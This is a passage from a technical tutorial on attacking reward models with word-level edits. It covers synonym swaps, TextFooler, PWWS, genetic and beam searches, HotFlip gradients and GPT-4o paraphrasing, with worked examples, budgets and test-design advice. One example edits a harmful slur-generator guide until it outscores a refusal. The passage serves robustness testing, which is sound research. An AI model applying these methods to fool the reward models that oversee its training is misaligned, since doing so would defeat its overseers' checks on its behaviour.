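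Each edited response must be compared with the original, not with the version from the previous round, because a text could pass every check against its predecessor and still end up far from the original. For example, a similarity of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11.5 degrees, and four steps of that size in the same direction make 46 degrees, or a similarity just under 0.7. Even a check against the original doesn't establish that people would still prefer the same response, and an edit that swaps "free" for "costly" may well pass it.

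The kept edits to the preferred response deserve the most suspicion. Random synonyms often make a text worse, and the attack keeps only the edits that lower this response's score, so it will tend to collect the damaging ones. Reporting the two contributions separately, as in the trace, shows how much of a flip depends on edits to the preferred response.

### Use as a baseline

The Vanilla Attack is most useful as a baseline for other attacks. A hypothetical 60% flip rate for a sophisticated attack means little until one knows how many pairs random edits would have flipped. A tester can find out by running three attacks with the same synonyms on the same pairs.

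| Attack | Pairs flipped | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits, all kept | 8% | The effect of rewording alone |
| Random edits, kept only when they help | 45% | 37 points from selecting by score |
| Search for the most important words | 60% | 15 points from choosing the words well |

With these results, anyone with a thesaurus and access to the scores could exploit most of the vulnerability. If the middle figure had been 12%, the reward model would have been fairly robust to casual tampering, and the search would have accounted for most of the attack's success.

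*reWordBench* shows roughly how much edits lower a reward model's accuracy without any selection. Its edits are designed by hand or generated automatically, without using the scores of the model under test. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of a reward model trained in the standard way still fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on ordinary chat examples, averaged over the edits that applied. Many of those edits were not word-level, and some were meant to confuse, such as appending "and true is true" five times. Automatic paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 5 points. Wu and colleagues expected edits targeted at a particular model to do more damage.

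The comparison is fair only if all the attacks edit the same responses, pass the same checks and query the reward model the same number of times. The count should include any queries used to test the importance of every word before changing any. Comparing the attacks at equal numbers of changed words also helps, because random edits may need to change much more of the text to reach the same success rate.

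Results also vary between runs because the edits are random. A tester should repeat the attack with different random seeds and report the average success rate and its spread. Counting a pair as flipped if any of five runs succeeds gives the attack five times the budget.

A low success rate for the Vanilla Attack is only weak evidence that a reward model is robust. The attack rejects any edit that doesn't help immediately, so it misses pairs of edits that work only in combination. It can also use most of its rounds on words that hardly affect the score.

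## Attacks that search for the words that matter most

A search attack uses some of its scorings to find out which words affect the score, then concentrates on those words. Researchers developed three of the best-known search attacks, the Genetic Attack, PWWS and TextFooler, in 2018 and 2019 to attack text classifiers, such as models that label a film review positive or negative. PWWS and TextFooler are still standard tests. For example, *RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting edited text, uses both. Shen and colleagues ran all three search attacks and the Vanilla Attack against reward models.

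### From a class probability to a reward

A text classifier gives each possible label a probability. The three attacks lower the probability of the correct label until another label is more probable. For a reward model, which has no labels, the counterpart is $\sigma(\text{margin})$, the Bradley-Terry model's predicted probability that a person would choose the preferred response.

If the attacker edits only one response, the other response's score stays fixed, and the attacker can work with the reward directly. Let the gain $G$ be the amount by which an edit reduces the margin. With a prime marking the edited text,

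$$G(y_w') = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_w') \quad \text{and} \quad G(y_l') = r(x, y_l') - r(x, y_l)$$

for the preferred and the dispreferred response. An attacker who edits both can run two separate searches. The ranking flips once the two gains add up to more than the original margin.

Because $\sigma$ always increases with the margin, ranking any set of edits to one response by reward or by probability gives the same order. TextFooler uses only this order, so it works equally well with either. PWWS and the Genetic Attack also use the size of the numbers, so the choice between rewards and probabilities affects them.

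### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler as a simple baseline. Applied to the preferred response, it works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and score what remains. The importance of word $i$ is $I_i = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_w^{-i})$, where $y_w^{-i}$ is the response without that word.
2. Sort the words by importance, and drop stop words such as "the", "when" and "none".
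3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms, and discard any with a different part of speech. The synonyms come from word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, and must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word.
4. Insert each remaining candidate into the response. Discard it if a sentence encoder, a model that represents whole sentences as numbers, finds that the meaning has changed too much.
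5. Score the candidates that pass. If any of them flips the ranking, return the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the score most, provided it lowers it at all, and move on to the next word.

When deleting a word changes the label, the original importance formula adds the rise in the new label's probability to the fall in the old label's. With only two responses to choose between, the rise equals the fall, so the importance doubles. A deletion that flips the ranking already causes a larger fall than any deletion that doesn't, so doubling doesn't change the words' order of importance, and the version for reward models can leave out the added term.

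When the attacker edits the dispreferred response, the top-ranked words are instead those whose removal raises the score most. These may be the words that led people to reject the response, such as an insult or a false claim. Replacing one with something milder can improve the response itself. An attack can also be harder in one direction than the other. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label a real news article fake, and much harder to make it label a fake one real.

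In the text of their paper, the similarity check compares the edited version with the original, but in the printed algorithm it compares the edited version with the one from the previous step, which lets small changes add up.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps this two-step design but uses the language model BERT to generate the replacements. It measures a word's importance by replacing the word with a mask token instead of deleting it. BERT then processes the unmasked text once and generates words that fit each position. On film reviews, the attack reduced a classifier's accuracy to 11.4%, changing 4.4% of the words and using 454 queries. TextFooler reduced it to 13.6%, changing 6.1% of the words and using 1,134 queries. BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so Li and colleagues filtered out antonyms when they attacked sentiment classifiers. An attack on a reward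 model needs the same filter, since "safe" and "unsafe" fit the same sentences.

### PWWS

Deleting a word shows how much the score depends on it, but not whether any synonym can exploit that. PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, measures both. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) defined it with class probabilities. Replacing these with the reward of the preferred response gives

$$S_i = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_w^{i \to \text{unknown}}), \qquad \Delta_i = \max_{c \in L_i} \big[ r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_w^{i \to c}) \big], \qquad H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}} \, \Delta_i .$$

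Here $y_w^{i \to c}$ is the response with word $i$ replaced by $c$, and $L_i$ is the set of WordNet synonyms for that word. The saliency $S_i$ is how much the score falls when an unknown-word token replaces the word. Many current language models have no such token, so a tester may have to delete the word instead. $\Delta_i$ is how much the score falls with the synonym that lowers it most. The attack sorts the words by $H_i$, then replaces them in that order until the ranking flips. It chooses every synonym based on the original text and does not update its choices as the text changes.

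The fraction in the formula for $H_i$ depends on the scale of the scores. With probabilities, the saliencies of two words in the same text can differ by at most 1, so one word can get at most $e$ (about 2.7) times the weight of another. Rewards have no such limit. On Eurus-RM, whose scores have a standard deviation of about 1,700, saliencies of 200 and 100 would give the first word $e^{100}$ times the weight of the second, and PWWS would rank words almost entirely by saliency. On QRM, with a standard deviation of 0.14, all the weights would be nearly equal, and PWWS would rank words almost entirely by the effect of their best synonym. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation avoids both extremes.

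PWWS also replaces each name with the most frequent name of the same type in texts from the other classes. With a reward model there are no other classes, and changing "Paris" to "London" can make a correct answer false. The version in the software library TextAttack leaves out this step because the step requires the full dataset and its labels. It never changes a word twice and leaves stop words alone, but it doesn't check whether the meaning stays the same. Its goal is to change a classifier's label, so a tester has to replace that goal with one based on the margin.

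### Ten words, ranked

Suppose a user asks how to get over a cold. The preferred response is "Please drink plenty of water and rest until you recover," which has ten words. In this example, with invented scores, the preferred response scores 2.0 and the dispreferred response scores 1.2, so an attacker has to lower the preferred response's score by more than 0.8 to reverse the ranking.

| Word | Fall when deleted | Best synonym | Fall with the synonym | PWWS score $H_i$ |
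|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.9 | none passes | – | – |
| rest | 0.7 | relax | 0.4 | 0.057 |
| Please | 0.5 | Kindly | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| recover | 0.4 | recuperate | 0.5 | 0.053 |
| drink | 0.3 | consume | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| plenty | 0.1 | lots | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| of, and, until, you | 0.0 | not edited | – | – |

We assume that the drops in score add up when several words change, and that PWWS tests saliency by deleting words. TextFooler tries "water" first but finds no acceptable synonym. It then changes "rest", "Please" and "recover", which lowers the score to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.0, and the ranking flips after the third edit. PWWS starts with "rest" and "recover", which lowers the score to 1.1 and flips the ranking after two edits.

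Now suppose an attacker uses the same synonyms but changes the five replaceable words in random order. The ranking flips only once both "rest" and "recover" have changed. The chance of that is 10% after two edits and 30% after three, and the attack needs four edits on average. If each replaceable word has three candidates and scoring the two original responses counts as two scorings, the totals are:

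| Order of words | Edits until the flip | Scorings |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3 | 21 |
| PWWS | 2 | 28 |
| Random | 4 on average | 14 on average |

Random order needs the most edits but the fewest scorings, because it skips ranking the words. The example also shows a weakness of ranking by deletion. The advice makes no sense without "water", so a good reward model should lower the score when that word is deleted. High importance therefore doesn't indicate a flaw in the reward model, and the most important words are often the hardest to replace without changing the meaning.

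### The Genetic Attack

TextFooler builds up a single edited text, one word at a time. The Genetic Attack, which Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, maintains a population of 60 edited texts and combines them. Applied to the dispreferred response, it has these steps:

1. Make 60 copies of the response and change one word in each. To do so, pick a word at random, favoring words with many near-synonyms. Take its eight nearest neighbors, keep the four that a language model rates as fitting the context best, and insert the one that gives the highest reward.
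2. Score the 60 texts. If the best one outscores the preferred response, stop.
3. Otherwise copy the best text unchanged into the next generation.
4. Fill the other 59 places with new texts. For each, draw two parents, giving texts with higher fitness a better chance. Take each word from one parent or the other with equal probability, then change one more word as in step 1.
5. Return to step 2, for up to 20 generations.

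For a classifier, the fitness of a text is the probability of the label the attacker wants. The counterpart for a reward model is

$$f(y_l') = \sigma\big(r(x, y_l') - r(x, y_w)\big),$$

the predicted probability that a person would choose the edited response over the preferred one. A text with a fitness of 0.3 becomes a parent three times as often as one with a fitness of 0.1. The raw reward would not work here, because it can be negative and a probability cannot. Adding 100 to every score would remove the negative numbers, but it would also make nearly every text equally likely to become a parent.

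Searching with a population can find some texts that the Vanilla Attack cannot. Step 1 inserts the best of the four candidates even if all four lower the reward, and low-reward texts still have some chance of becoming parents. Two edits that work only in combination can therefore stay in the population long enough to end up in the same text.

Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier of film reviews, using reviews of up to 100 words and allowing it to change at most 20% of the words. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Repeating the word-changing routine on a single text succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. Some of the improvement may come from trying more texts, because a full run of the Genetic Attack scores about 5,000 texts ($60 \times 4 + 20 \times 59 \times 4$), compared with about 80 for changing 20 words in a single text.

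### How much the choice of words matters

Two experiments on classifiers gave seemingly conflicting results about the value of ranking words by importance. Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's ranking with a random choice of words and kept the share of changed words the same. On film reviews, this raised the classifier's accuracy after the attack from 11.5% to 68.3%, and on news articles from 12.5% to 80.8%. But *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) found that random order sometimes did as well as ranking, in tests that let every attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of words.

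The ten-word example shows how both can be right. Random order succeeded only 30% of the time after three edits, but always by the fifth. Ranking helps a great deal when the attacker may change only a few words, but much less when there is no limit. The limit usually matters for reward models, because each extra edit could change which response people prefer.

Yoo and colleagues' benchmark compares search methods by giving each one the same synonyms and the same checks on meaning. Earlier papers had often introduced a new search method together with new synonyms or looser checks, so nobody could tell which change had raised the success rate. The table shows the benchmark's results for a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, with synonyms from WordNet. The last column gives the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model.

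| Search method | Success rate | Queries per success | Words changed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% | 125% |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% | 99% |
| PWWS | 58.2% | 395 | 6.1% | 66% |
| Genetic Attack | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% | 77% |
| Greedy search | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% | 50% |
| Beam search, eight texts | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% | 46% |

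Greedy search tries every replacement for every word at each step and keeps the best resulting text. Beam search does the same but keeps the best eight. Ranking words by deletion doubled the number of queries for almost no increase in success, though it changed fewer words. The Genetic Attack used more than five times as many queries as greedy search and succeeded slightly less often. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long inputs because the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text, while for greedy and beam search it grows with the square of the length.

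The choice of synonyms mattered far more than the search method. On the same reviews, attacks that ranked words by deletion succeeded 33.7% of the time with synonyms from word embeddings, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet, a database that describes words by small units of meaning. Ranking also helped more with HowNet, where random order succeeded only 72.3% of the time. If a tester runs TextFooler with one source of synonyms and an augmentation attack with another, the synonyms alone may explain the difference in flips.

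Random order in this benchmark is still stronger than plain augmentation, because it tries all the synonyms for each word and keeps the best. Ren and colleagues included a weaker baseline that picks both the word and the synonym at random. On film reviews, it reduced one classifier's accuracy from 87% to 45%. Replacing words in reading order with the best synonym for each reduced it to 10%, and PWWS reduced it to 5.5%. Most of the improvement over the random baseline thus came from choosing the synonym well. PWWS's ordering mainly reduced the number of edits, replacing 3.8% of the words, against 15% for the attack in reading order. On a ten-topic question dataset, PWWS reduced one classifier's accuracy to 53.0%, against 62.5% for the attack in reading order, but replaced almost as many words (35% against 37%).

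The Vanilla Attack falls between Ren and colleagues' random baseline and Yoo and colleagues' random order because it tries one random edit at a time and keeps each edit only if it helps. Neither paper tested that combination.

### Equal budgets

Suppose both responses have 200 words. Two hundred rounds of the Vanilla Attack take 402 scorings. TextFooler would use all 402 before making an edit, with 2 for the originals and 400 for the deletions. With 2,000 scorings, TextFooler could try a few synonyms for most of the important words, and the Vanilla Attack would probably be running out of helpful edits. Because the outcome of a comparison can depend on the budget, a tester should plot the share of flipped pairs against the number of scorings instead of reporting the share at a single budget.

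Yoo and colleagues found that, on classifiers, random order did better than ranking by deletion at the smallest query budgets and worse at larger ones. Some later attacks avoid the queries that ranking by deletion needs. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written text, describes an attack called ABP that uses prior knowledge to rank words. One version of ABP sends no queries to the target model.

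Tamber and colleagues found that a small search budget can also make a reward model seem robust when it isn't. Their searches score 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or at most about 131,000 candidates per response.

With enough hardware, TextFooler may finish sooner than the Vanilla Attack despite using more scorings. All 400 deletions can go through the reward model in a few large batches, whereas each round of the Vanilla Attack has to wait for the previous one. A tester who pays for each query to a remote model would care only about the number of scorings.

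A second plot, of the share of flipped pairs against the percentage of words changed, would show whether an attack makes up for poor word choices by changing more of the response.

### Evidence from reward models

No study appears to have compared search with augmentation on reward models at an equal budget. Shen and colleagues came closest by running the Vanilla Attack and the three search attacks on the same reward models, but they plot accuracy against the number of perturbations and don't report how many scorings each attack used. The Vanilla Attack may also have been the only one to edit both responses, which would have given it an advantage. Their curves therefore show that both kinds of attack lower accuracy, but not which is more efficient.

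Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, got much weaker results from TextFooler. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones on its preferences. For each of 128 prompts, they generated 50 edited responses with TextFooler, chose one by reward difference, and paired it with the original. An attack succeeded if the small model and the large one disagreed about which of the two responses was better. TextFooler succeeded on 18.8% of the test prompts. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the rate was low because TextFooler was not designed for pairs of responses and dates from a time of weaker models such as BERT.

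TextFooler never succeeded under a stricter criterion, which required the small model to score the edited response above average and the large model to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. A good synonym swap barely changes the quality of a response, so an attack that preserves meaning could hardly meet this criterion. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often TextFooler would flip a reward model's preference between two different answers that people had ranked.

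The best evidence on the quality of the edited text comes from Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*. As part of a method for filtering training prompts, they used search attacks, including PWWS, BERT-Attack and a genetic attack, to edit dispreferred responses until these outscored the preferred ones. They then measured how likely their policy was to write the edited responses. The average log-probability, adjusted for length, was between −9.2 and −9.9 for these three attacks, compared with −1.8 and −3.1 for responses from two other methods. If these are natural logarithms per token, the policy gave a typical token of the edited text a probability between one in 10,000 and one in 20,000.

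Lu and colleagues blame incoherent edits that damage fluency. Their printed examples suggest that lost capital letters are another cause. For example, "minMaxSalaryComparision" has become "minmaxsalarycomparision". This would make the text less likely whichever synonyms the attack chose. The original answers come from StackExchange and often contain code, which the loss of capitals can break. Lu and colleagues did not run a random augmentation attack, so their figures don't show whether searching produces better or worse text than random edits.

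## Edits guided by gradients and language models

TextFooler scores the text once per word to rank the words before it tries any replacements. An attacker who can compute gradients can estimate the effect of every possible replacement at every position from one forward and backward pass. HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers, works this way. In early 2026, Tamber and colleagues adapted it to reward models and ran it alongside two attacks that need only scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, from May 2026, uses gradients only to pick the words and has a language model do the rewriting.

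### One gradient for every swap

A language model first converts each token into an embedding. Hold the prompt fixed, and let the response consist of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ with embeddings $e(t_1), \dots, e(t_n)$. The reward is then a function of these embeddings. If $g_i$ is its gradient at position $i$, a small shift $d$ in the embedding there changes the reward by about $d^\top g_i$. Replacing token $t_i$ with token $v$ shifts the embedding by $e(v) - e(t_i)$, so

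$$r(x, y^{i \to v}) - r(x, y) \approx \big(e(v) - e(t_i)\big)^\top g_i .$$

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the estimate in this form, with a model's loss in place of the reward. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) derived it from one-hot vectors, which have one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 for the item in use and 0 for all others. A swap changes the old item's entry from 1 to 0 and the new item's entry from 0 to 1, so the estimated change is the gradient at the new entry minus the gradient at the old one. By the chain rule, the gradient at the entry for $v$ equals $e(v)^\top g_i$, so the two forms are equivalent.

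The attacker looks for the swap with the largest estimate to raise the dispreferred response's score, or the one with the most negative estimate to lower the preferred response's score.

A response of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 allow about 20 million single-token swaps. Scoring them all directly would take 20 million runs of the reward model. Estimating their scores from gradients takes one forward pass, one backward pass, and a matrix multiplication.

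### Why the estimate needs a real scoring

The formula is exact only for infinitely small shifts, but a swap jumps from one embedding to another, and the error grows roughly with the square of the distance between them. Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of thousands, the gradient at the word "decent" were $(2, -1)$, and the attacker wanted to raise the score. The true changes in the last column are invented.

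| Replacement | Shift in the embedding | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | (0.4, −0.8) | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| good | (0.4, −0.1) | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| okay | (0.1, 0.4) | −0.2 | −0.1 |

An attacker who trusted the estimate would choose "excellent". Scoring the top two would reveal that "good" is better.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) measured how often the gradient identifies the best token in attacks on dense retrievers, models that score how relevant a passage is to a query. The gradient's first choice was the best token 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. The figures may differ for reward models, but they support using the gradient to shortlist tokens and then choosing among them by the model's own scores. *White-to-Black* (2019) made the same change to HotFlip for classifiers, which required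 many more runs of the model.

The estimate also covers only one swap at a time. A swap changes the gradients at the other positions, so adding two estimates from the original text can give an inaccurate total. Ebrahimi and colleagues recomputed the gradient after each flip for attacks, and applied many flips from one gradient only when they needed training examples quickly.

An attacker also has to divide the shortlist among the positions. Su and colleagues' baseline, a version of HotFlip, picks a random position, scores the most promising tokens there, and keeps the best one if it helps. If none helps, it can later pick the same position and score the same tokens again. Their own method divides the shortlist evenly among all positions, so for a passage of 30 tokens and a shortlist of 150, it takes the top five tokens at each position. If none of the 150 helps, it moves on to the next five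 at each. Against one retriever, this raised the success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points.

Gradient-guided attacks select replacements from a list of tokens, many of which are fragments of words. When the selected tokens are joined into text, the tokenizer may split that text differently. The final check should therefore score the written-out text, since that is what a reward model would receive in use.

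HotFlip was designed to change characters, and changing a single character rarely alters a text's meaning. It fooled a character-level news classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues required the classifier to be 90% confident in its wrong answer. For a word-level classifier of film reviews, they allowed a swap only if the two words had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they left stop words alone. Under these limits, the attack succeeded on only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labeled correctly. The gradient only ranks the allowed words, so the attack fails when none of them would change the classifier's answer. Without the limits, HotFlip can choose any word in the vocabulary, and the result is usually nonsense.

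### Masked-model swaps and string edits

A masked language model fills in blanks. The attacker hides a word in the response, has the model generate words that fit the gap, and scores the resulting texts with the reward model. Tamber and colleagues use ModernBERT-large to generate the words and a search to choose among the edited texts. The masked model is separate from the reward model and does not use its scores, so the attacker needs only black-box access to the reward model.

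These swaps tend to fit their immediate context, so the text is much easier to read than HotFlip's output. But they can still change the meaning, and these errors accumulate. In one of the paper's examples, the attack targets a retriever, using a passage about trees and a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic. After 113 swaps in its second half, the passage mentions coffee twice, along with rats that crave it. This makes it slightly relevant to the query, so part of the rise in score is justified. A rise can also be partly justified when swaps push a harmful answer towards a refusal, as with the warning that appeared in the slur-generator example.

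The third attack, which the paper calls "rudimentary", inserts, deletes or swaps characters, and duplicates, deletes or swaps words. It needs no vocabulary, second model or gradient. Because it mixes character-level and word-level edits, its success rate doesn't measure how well a reward model withstands word-level edits alone.

The kinds of edit differed in efficiency in the slur-generator example, where the attacker could change only the text from the answer's sixth step onwards. The dispreferred response outscored the preferred one after 195 masked-model swaps, 371 HotFlip swaps or 4,295 string edits. One example is weak evidence about the averages. The number of string edits is also far above the 512-step limit in the paper's main tests, so the example must have used a longer search or counted several edits per step.

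### The beam search

All three kinds of edit go through the same search, which changes only the dispreferred response. It is a beam search that keeps 16 edited texts, called beams, from one step to the next:

1. Make 16 variants of each beam with the chosen kind of edit, which gives 256 new texts.
2. Score all of them with the reward model.
3. If any text outscores the preferred response, stop and record the number of steps.
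4. Otherwise keep the 16 highest-scoring texts as the new beams. At most eight of them may come from the previous step.
5. Repeat for up to 512 steps, then record a failure.

The fourth step allows old texts to stay, so the search never loses its best text so far. It also requires at least eight beams to be new, so the search keeps exploring even when every new text is worse than the old ones. In that case, the Vanilla Attack would reject all the new texts and keep its current one.

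A small example with made-up scores shows why this matters. The search has two beams, makes two variants of each, and can keep only one old text. The preferred response scores 2.0, and the dispreferred one starts at 1.0.

| Step | Beams at the start | New variants | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.2, 1.1 | 1.05, 0.9 from the first; 1.0, 0.7 from the second | 1.2 (old), 1.05 (new) |
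| 3 | 1.2, 1.05 | 1.3, 1.15 from the first; 2.1, 0.8 from the second | Flip at 2.1 |

The winning text in step 3 comes from one that lowered the score in step 2. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded the earlier text and reached a score of 1.3.

In Tamber and colleagues' tests, a failed attack takes 131,072 scorings, compared with 402 for the Vanilla Attack on a 200-word answer. They attacked three dispreferred responses for each of 100 prompts, so one kind of edit could take up to 39 million scorings per reward model, though successful attacks stop early. The HotFlip test, their most demanding, took about 24 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for each model with 3 billion parameters, or just under five minutes per response.

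Most of that computation goes to checking the variants. The original HotFlip also used a beam search, but it ranked sequences of flips by adding up their estimated effects, recomputing the gradient after each flip. With 16 beams and 512 steps, that would take about 8,200 forward passes and as many backward passes. Scoring all 256 variants at every step takes 16 times as many forward passes, which is reasonable because the gradient's first choice is often wrong.

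### Gradient-guided paraphrasing

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes an attack on both responses that produces readable text. It starts from a pair that the reward model ranks correctly and works as follows:

1. Score both responses. If the margin is zero or negative, stop and report success.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin with respect to the embedding of every token in the two responses.
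3. Take the length of the gradient at each token as that token's importance, and pick the five most important tokens in each response.
4. Have the language model GPT-4o rewrite each response at those five positions, with instructions to keep the edits local and the meaning unchanged.
5. Return to step 1 with the rewritten responses, for up to 15 rounds. After the last rewrite, check the margin once more.

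The paper's main text defines importance by the gradient of each response's own reward, while its algorithm uses the gradient of the margin. The two definitions are equivalent for a model that scores responses separately, because each response affects the margin only through its own reward. The dispreferred response's reward is subtracted, but the minus sign doesn't change the gradient's length.

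The five chosen tokens make up a quarter of a 20-token response but only 2.5% of a 200-token one. The edits also extend beyond these tokens. In the example about alcohol, the preferred response originally began "Sounds like alcohol is something you use to calm down", and the final version begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". Some of these edits are closer to sentence-level than word-level.

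### Guided in position, random in direction

The algorithm keeps every rewrite, whether it widens or narrows the margin, because it never compares a response's new score with its old one. GPT-4o receives no scores and gets the same instructions for the response whose reward should fall as for the one whose reward should rise.

The gradient could have supplied a direction, but the attack uses only its length. HotFlip's estimate for a swap can be written as

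$$\big(e(v) - e(t_i)\big)^\top g_i = \lVert e(v) - e(t_i) \rVert \; \lVert g_i \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the shift and the gradient. The length $\lVert g_i \rVert$ depends only on the position. A large value means that some shift there would change the score a lot, though there may be no real word in that direction. The choice of word determines the other two factors, including the sign. In the earlier table, "good" and "okay" are equally far from "decent" and share the same gradient, yet one raises the score and the other lowers it. Gradient-guided paraphrasing is therefore guided in position and random in direction.

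The attack can still flip many pairs because it gets up to 15 attempts and stops at the first success. Suppose the margin starts at 1.0 and each round changes it by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.4. The margin would be at or below zero after round 15 in about 26% of cases, but it would reach zero at some point in about 43%. If the attack rewrote less sensitive words and each change were half as large, the share reaching zero at some point would fall to about 15%. The gradient therefore helps by making the random changes larger. With the larger changes, more than 99% of these pairs would flip if the attacker also judged each response separately and kept only the rewrites that helped.

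That rule would require no extra scoring, since the algorithm already scores both responses at the start of each round. It would only have to store the previous versions and go back to them. GPT-4o runs at a temperature of 0.7, which makes its output vary, so a second request for the same five positions would usually give a different rewrite. Another repair is to use the slope as well as the size of the gradient. According to *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025), PRADA, an attack on search-ranking models, finds key tokens by the size of the gradient and then uses the slope to choose synonyms.

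Keeping every rewrite has one advantage. An attack that selects edits by score tends to collect those that really make the preferred response worse, whereas this attack uses scores only to decide when to stop. Its flips therefore better reflect how ordinary rewording affects a reward model. A failed attack, however, is weak evidence of robustness, because later rounds may have undone a few rewrites that happened to lower the margin. The algorithm returns the original pair after a failure, so a tester who wants to know how close it came to a flip has to save the margins during the run.

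The paper reports no run in which GPT-4o rewrote randomly chosen words, so its results don't show how much the gradient contributed. GPT-4o could also change the scores through its writing style alone, for instance by polishing a clumsy dispreferred response. Running the same loop with random positions would measure the effect of GPT-4o's rewriting without the gradient, and the difference between the two runs would show the gradient's contribution.

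### Access, readability and cost

The last column lists the maximum work each attack can require, per dispreferred response for the first three attacks and per pair for the last one.

| Attack | Access to the reward model | Source of the new wording | Readability | Maximum work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String edits | Scores | Random edits | Garbled | 131,072 scorings |
| Masked-model swaps | Scores | ModernBERT-large | Mostly readable, but the meaning drifts | 131,072 scorings, plus runs of ModernBERT-large |
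| HotFlip swaps | Scores and gradients | Gradient estimates | Mostly nonsense | 131,072 scorings, plus gradients |
| Gradient-guided paraphrasing | Scores and gradients | GPT-4o | Fluent | 32 scorings, 15 gradients of the margin, 30 calls to GPT-4o |

The paraphrasing attack takes little compute because it tries one rewrite per response in each round, while the beam search tries 256 edits. This difference makes the two attacks hard to compare. A tester could give the paraphrasing attack more rewrites per round and keep the best, or limit the beam search to a few hundred scorings.

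Tamber and colleagues found that masked-model swaps often flip a reward model's preference in fewer edits than HotFlip swaps, even though HotFlip has white-box access. Masked-model swaps also leave text that a person can still read and judge. Any edit to the preferred response must keep it readable, which rules out unrestricted HotFlip swaps and string edits there. Black-box attacks can also produce unreadable text, as does the one in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, which needs only the reward model's scores.

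Gradients can also mislead a tester about how robust a model is. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) shows how to alter a classifier so that its gradients highlight unimportant words. Against one altered model, HotFlip usually wasted its first swap on the first word of the text. Before the change, HotFlip flipped 31.7% of the examples with a single swap; afterwards, a similar share needed two. Against another altered model, it tried all the stop words before it reached the words that mattered. A reward model's gradients can be a poor guide even if nobody has tampered with it, so a tester who finds that HotFlip fails should run an attack that uses only scores before concluding that the model is robust.

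## Checking that the edited pair still deserves its label

Word-level tests give wrong results mainly when an edit changes which response is better, either by damaging the preferred response or by improving the dispreferred one. The reward model should then change its ranking, but the tester records the change as an error.

### Damage and improvement

An edit can keep every fact in the preferred response and still make it the worse of the two, because people also care about tone, clarity and grammar. This damage is harder to see than when a swap makes a correct answer false. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from text classification. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning, but it changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern from early modern English. That task is unusual for a classifier, but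 reward models are routinely supposed to respond to style.

The warnings and endorsements appended to responses in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* are a borderline case. In one pair, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The preferred response correctly gives August 2, 1776, and the dispreferred one gives July 4. The attacker adds a warning to the first and an endorsement to the second. Someone who knows the date will still prefer the first response despite its false warning, but someone who doesn't might reasonably choose the second.

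The same paper's paraphrase of the conversation about alcohol looks fairer. The dispreferred response changes from "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake" to "It's good to hear you're finding enjoyment in your alcohol consumption", which is no better. The preferred response now opens with "Wow" and sounds a little flippant, but its advice is the same. Most people would probably rank the two as before, so the reward model's flip looks like a real error.

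In the slur-generator example from Tamber and colleagues, the edits improve the dispreferred response. That response was originally an eight-step guide, and the preferred response is a refusal. The attacker edited only steps six to eight, making 195 swaps in about 150 words, or more than one per word on average. Step six was originally to make sure the generator produces a wide variety of slurs. The edited step, in broken English, is to check that the output is not a slur and to adjust the code until the generator is almost useless. The last step now includes a statement that the guide can't be allowed, in addition to the closing warning that such content is illegal.

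The edits changed the response's meaning, but it is probably still worse than a plain refusal because steps one to five are intact, including the advice on writing a script that combines base words into slurs. The reward model's switch to preferring the edited response is therefore probably an error, even though the response deserved some of its higher score. If the attacker had edited all eight steps, the word swaps might have turned the whole guide into a refusal, and the switch would have been little evidence of an error.

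### Limits on edits, similarity and fluency

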